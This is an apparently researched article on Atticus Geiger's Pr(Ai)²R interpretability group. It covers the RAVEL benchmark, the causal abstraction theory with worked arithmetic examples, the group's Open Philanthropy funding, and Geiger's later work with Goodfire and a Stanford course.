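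The call for benchmarks led to results quickly. In February 2024 Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced a test of whether a method can find one fact in a language model and leave related facts alone. Geiger is again listed under the group only. Suppose a method claims to have found where a model stores a city's continent. The test runs the model on a prompt about Paris, but sets that feature to the value it takes for Tokyo. Asked for the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". Asked what people in Paris speak, it should still answer "French". A method's score is the average of its success on the two requirements:

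$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is the share of swaps that change the target fact as predicted, and Iso, short for isolation, is the share that leave the other facts unchanged. A method that swaps all of the model's information about Paris would get a high Cause score and a low Iso score. The data cover 3,552 cities, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The test cases use either names or prompts that were not in the method's training data. On Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, the best method was a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once.

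That result comes from a team that includes the inventors of DAS, but the benchmark is public and any method can do badly on it. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, soon used part of it to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a network's internal values as a much larger set of features. Three of the four they tried did worse than the network's own neurons. In the 2024 talk, Geiger asked researchers for more discipline of this kind, including stating in advance what would count as success. The example he wanted them to follow was Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that, by his account, had tested its own explanations so strictly that it gave up on the approach.

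### The grant and its date

The group's only grant with a published amount is $737,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy often pays its grants, also lists it. Good Ventures lists a separate gift of $743,500 for interpretability research under Potts at Stanford. Neither funder has published how the group's money is divided between research, course materials and mentorship.

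The dates for the group's grant conflict. Good Ventures' entry for the grant, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, has an award date of September 2024. But Geiger's CV from April 2024 already listed an Open Philanthropy grant for the group, for 2023 to 2025. In October 2023, 11 months before the recorded award, the acknowledgments in the sentiment paper stated that Geiger "is supported by a grant from Open Philanthropy".

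These could all be the same grant. Open Philanthropy might have approved it in 2023 and recorded it a year later, using the date of some administrative step. The grant in the CV and the one in the record both run for about two years, which is consistent with this.

There could also have been two grants, with the $737,000 as a renewal. An earlier grant might not appear under the group's name because it went to Geiger personally or through another organisation. The descriptions fit this reading too, since the grant in the CV is for starting a group, while the funders describe support for research, a course and mentoring. However, neither funder's entry for the $737,000 mentions an earlier grant or describes the money as a renewal.

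The number of grants affects any estimate of the group's size. If there was one, the group may have had to make $737,000 last from its founding into 2025. If there were two, it received an unknown amount more, and its money probably lasted into 2026.

### Legal form

Geiger calls the group a "non-profit", which could mean that it is a registered charity or only that it doesn't sell anything. Many small research projects never register and instead work through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives grants for them. Ashgro, for example, does this for AI safety projects and also handles their accounting, expenses and staff administration. Such an arrangement would suit a remote group with one known leader, but no sponsor appears in Geiger's CV or on the funders' pages.

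They also do not mention a board, a place of registration or annual accounts. Good Ventures' page for the organisation gives its name but no description. It is therefore unclear whether October 2023 marks a legal registration, the first payment or the month when Geiger began work. It is also unclear who employed him after he left Stanford, whether anyone else drew a salary, and whether the interns were paid.

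## 2024 to 2026: the group's work, its differences from a university lab, and Geiger's move to Goodfire

Geiger is the only member of the group the funders name, but *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists three more. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published this long theoretical paper, which is behind Geiger's claim that one theory covers the field, in May 2025. Four of its eleven authors give the Pr(Ai)²R Group as their affiliation: Geiger, Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan. The other seven, including Icard, Potts, Jing Huang and Zhengxuan Wu, were at Stanford.

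Geiger and colleagues submitted the paper in January 2023, nine months before the group began, and revised it until December 2024. So the group finished a project that had started at Stanford, with mostly Stanford people and a grant from Open Philanthropy. The reviewers thanked in the paper include Sander Beckers, whose work with Joseph Halpern supplied the theory of abstraction for the 2021 paper.

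### What *Causal Abstraction* added

A network rarely keeps each concept in its own neuron. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, which means that they help to represent several concepts at once, so a researcher has to look for other units, such as the directions that DAS finds. But someone who can choose any units at all needs a rule for what counts as a separate one. Geiger and colleagues took their rule from ordinary interventions on variables, which have two properties:

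1. Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order.
2. Setting the same variable twice leaves only the second value.

They call a set of operations that behaves this way an *intervention algebra*. One of their examples uses the digits of a whole number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 1 and the last digit to 9 gives 419 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 1 and then to 5 gives 452, as if the first change had never happened. The digits of a single number therefore behave as separate variables. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 breaks the second rule, because flipping twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as flipping once.

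Geiger and colleagues then define *modular features* as variables that obey both rules after a researcher translates the network's values into new coordinates without losing any information. The rotation in DAS is one such translation. If networks store concepts along straight directions, as the *linear representation hypothesis* holds, rotations would always be enough. Geiger and colleagues considered this assumption too restrictive. They wanted to determine by experiment which features are useful for explaining a given network.

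This freedom is also the theory's weak point, as Sutter and colleagues showed in the same year with their theorem about unlimited mappings. The journal paper gives no general rule for limiting the mappings.

The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A researcher chooses how to compare the network's state with the simple model's, which interventions to test and how to combine the results into one score. Counting matching outputs and averaging over all pairs of inputs is one set of choices, and it gives interchange intervention accuracy. An average could hide failures on a few dangerous inputs, so Geiger and colleagues suggest that some uses may need a perfect match on a particular set of inputs and a looser match on others.

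### How much of the field the theory covers

The claim to cover the field's methods is easiest to accept for *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one part of a network. Suppose again that a network adds three digits by computing S = x + y and then S + z. Three comparisons separate the effects of changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6):

- **Total effect.** The output rises from 6 to 15, a difference of 9.
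- **Indirect effect.** Keep (1, 2, 3) as the input but give S its value from (4, 5, 6). The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is 6 more than before.
- **Direct effect.** Use (4, 5, 6) as the input but give S its value from (1, 2, 3). The output is 3 + 6 = 9, which is 3 more than before.

Mediation analysis uses an interchange intervention to measure the indirect effect as a change in the output, while a test of causal abstraction compares the output with a prediction.

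*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits less well. It too starts from a simple algorithm, but to test a variable it swaps in values only from inputs on which that variable is the same. With (1, 2, 3) as the base, a suitable source for S would be (0, 3, 7), since 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 are equal, and the network should still return 6. The researcher never changes S in the algorithm to work out what the new answer should be. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the whole method with the same kind of three-variable model they use for an ablation, which doesn't include the algorithm the researcher set out to test.

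Other methods fit the theory only under certain conditions. A sparse autoencoder would be a translation into new variables if it could rebuild the network's values perfectly, but in practice some error always remains. Integrated gradients, a way of scoring how much each neuron contributes to an answer, can reproduce an interchange intervention if the researcher replaces its usual baseline of zero with values from a source input, though the authors admit that this is an inefficient way to do the intervention. LIME, which uses a simple model to approximate a network's answers on inputs close to one example, fits the theory only as a comparison of answers, so two networks that give the same answers get the same explanation even if they compute them differently.

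How much the theory covers also depends on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Geiger's slides for a 2026 Stanford course, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present four definitions based on a 2024 paper by Saphra and Wiegreffe. The broad technical definition includes any research that describes a model's internals. The journal paper adopts the narrow technical definition, which includes only research on causal mechanisms. Under that definition, a theory of causation will naturally cover most of the field.

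For a reader comparing methods, the differences are more useful than the claim of unity. Geiger and colleagues write out the causal model behind each method, which shows that a mediation study and a scrubbing experiment support different conclusions even if both are reported as successful. They also said openly that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or training objective designed around interpretability, and that their own interchange intervention training was among the methods that had not yet been used this way.

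### Members, papers and benchmarks

Chaudhary and Chauhan each wrote a 2024 paper with Geiger as the second and only other author, a common arrangement when a student does the work and a supervisor guides it. Chaudhary's was the test of sparse autoencoders on facts about cities. The title of Chauhan's NeurIPS workshop paper is its finding: *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*. Both papers are consistent with the remote internships for students in other countries that Geiger describes in his CV, but an affiliation doesn't show whether Chaudhary, Chauhan and Zur were employees, interns or volunteers. Zur had written a paper with Geiger and Potts before the group existed.

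Geiger also began to appear last in lists of authors, a place that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher on a project. ML Anthology, an online bibliography, has 20 of his papers. He is last on none of the six from 2021 to 2023, but on five of the 14 from 2024 to 2026. The bibliography is incomplete (it omits RAVEL), and a few of the 2024 entries are conference versions of papers from 2023. Even so, Geiger had clearly begun to supervise research as well as do it.

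One of the five is *HyperDAS* (2025), an attempt to automate interpretability with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the settings for another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Geiger combined several simple models to describe a network more accurately than a single model could. Single models had also fallen short in the 2021 study of BERT, where even the best simple model left most examples unexplained.

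Geiger delivered the promised benchmarks, but always with people from outside the group. He hosts the RAVEL data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data sets, and belongs to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's organisation there. The paper on that benchmark, presented at ICML in 2025, has 23 authors, including Geiger (listed second), Zur, Huang and David Bau of Northeastern University.

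*AxBench*, another ICML paper from 2025, which Geiger wrote with Wu, Potts and others, is about steering language models. Its subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, states the result. The paper makes the kind of comparison that Geiger had called for in his 2024 talk. Both this result and Chaudhary's come from researchers with a stake in rival methods, but the two studies tested different abilities and both were unfavourable to sparse autoencoders.

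The course materials are harder to find. The journal paper comes with a free notebook that readers can run to repeat the DAS experiment on two pairs of objects, but it is only one lesson, and it is part of the *pyvene* tutorials on the Stanford NLP Group's account.

### Compared with a university lab

Open Philanthropy also funded interpretability research at Stanford and Northeastern, which allows a rough comparison with the group. Good Ventures lists the Stanford gift, and Open Philanthropy describes the Northeastern grant, which followed earlier support from November 2022.

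| Recipient | Research leader | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(Ai)²R Group | Atticus Geiger | $737,000 | Two years |
| Stanford University | Christopher Potts | $743,500 | Not stated |
| Northeastern University | David Bau | $1,095,017 | Two years |

The group received almost as much as Potts and about two thirds as much as Bau, a striking sum given that Geiger had just finished a doctorate. But the money covers different costs in an independent group than in a university lab. A professor normally has a university salary, an office and staff who handle contracts and accounts. Universities recover part of these costs by taking a share of many research grants, known as overhead, and often take less from gifts. An independent group avoids university overhead but has to pay for its own administration or pay a fiscal sponsor to do it. Without accounts from either side, nobody can tell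 whether Geiger or Potts had more left for research.

The bigger difference is that Stanford and Northeastern award degrees and a doctoral student there can spend years on one line of research, as Geiger had, while his group could offer a project, supervision and perhaps a published paper. But Geiger could choose interns without waiting for a university to admit them, and they did not have to move to the United States. For a student far from any interpretability lab, these advantages might matter more than a degree.

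Geiger also gave up teaching. At Stanford he had been a teaching assistant for three courses and had given four guest lectures. Leading a nonprofit left more time for research, but professors meet many of their future collaborators by teaching them, and a remote group has no classes to recruit from.

A university lab is also less dependent on any one grant. Potts and Bau could expect to keep their jobs when a grant ended, and Potts had corporate funders too. The group has no known funder besides Open Philanthropy, so it could have ended if Open Philanthropy had decided not to renew the grant.

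The group had its own name and budget, but in daily research it belonged to the same network of people as the university labs. Potts and Bau, who each led one of these two university projects, co-wrote more than half of the 14 papers from 2024 to 2026 in ML Anthology's list, with Potts on five and Bau on another three. Most of the 14 appeared at the same large conferences where Geiger had published as a student. The group's most distinctive addition was probably its remote interns, who might otherwise have had no way into that network.

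### Goodfire and the Stanford course

By the fall of 2025, Geiger was working with Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco. He and Tom McGrath of Goodfire had already contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey with 29 authors that first came out that January. For a fellowship programme that fall, Goodfire named Geiger as its researcher for "causal analysis" and cited the August 2025 defence of causal abstraction as an example of the work. None of these documents gives the date of the move or the reason for it. If the group's grant was running out by then, money may have been part of the reason.

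Goodfire's fellowship and the group's internships have a similar purpose but different terms. Fellows work full time in the San Francisco office for three months, while the group's interns could work from another country. Fellows receive a salary and computing resources, collaborate with a senior researcher and may be offered a permanent job.

Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI has explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the outside organisations that will evaluate AI alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside OpenAI.

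Geiger also went back to teaching. In fall 2025 he gave a guest lecture on causal methods in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford, and Goodfire published the recording. In spring 2026, Stanford offered CS221M, a new course on the internal structure of neural networks, with Icard, Geiger, Zur and Huang as instructors. Stanford listed Geiger under Goodfire and the other three under Stanford. Goodfire helped organise the course and supplied its manager.

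The ten-week course began with five weeks of lectures built around interactive notebooks. Students started with tests of a model's answers, then went on to probes, steering, causal abstraction and mediation analysis, and finally to automated methods. This is roughly the order in which Geiger's research had developed. The reading included the papers on DAS and Boundless DAS. Four weeks of guest lectures followed, with speakers including Potts, Bau and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the "interpretability illusion" paper. More than 200 students applied, far more than the staff had expected.

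CS221M is the closest thing on record to the course materials that Open Philanthropy had paid the group to create. Two of its four instructors had been members of the group, and the instructors planned to make most of the materials public. But Stanford's course page doesn't mention the group or the grant, so there is no direct evidence that the grant helped fund the course.

Geiger's research in 2026 stayed close to his question from the Stanford years of how a network stores information and uses it later. *Mixing Mechanisms*, a paper with Yoav Gur-Arieh and Mor Geva for the 2026 ICLR conference, examines how language models retrieve "bound entities", things that a text has linked together. For example, a model that reads "the coin is in the red box and the key is in the blue box" must connect each object with the right box to say where the key is. The paper's main claim is that models combine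 more than one mechanism to do this. If so, a simple causal model with a single mechanism would describe only part of the process, much as in Geiger's work with Pîslar and Magliacane.

Goodfire lists the paper among its own research, dated October 2025. In May 2026 it added *The World Inside Neural Networks*, with Geiger as first author, alongside several studies of the geometry of networks' internal values. One of those studies steers networks along curved surfaces instead of straight lines. *Causal Abstraction* had left this possibility open because it did not assume that every concept has a straight direction.

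### Whether the group still exists

In January 2026, Geiger's website still described him as "currently" the principal investigator of the Pr(Ai)²R Group. The final version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from September 2025, also lists the group as his affiliation, although he may have kept it from the January 2025 draft.

Neither is strong evidence that the group was still active. The website doesn't mention Goodfire, where Geiger had been working for months, and it directs visitors to Google Scholar for up-to-date information. Two months later, Stanford's course page listed Geiger under Goodfire alone and Zur under Stanford. Neither Geiger nor the funders appear to have announced that the group had closed. Most likely, the group stopped taking on new projects around the time Geiger joined Goodfire, and the website was out of date.
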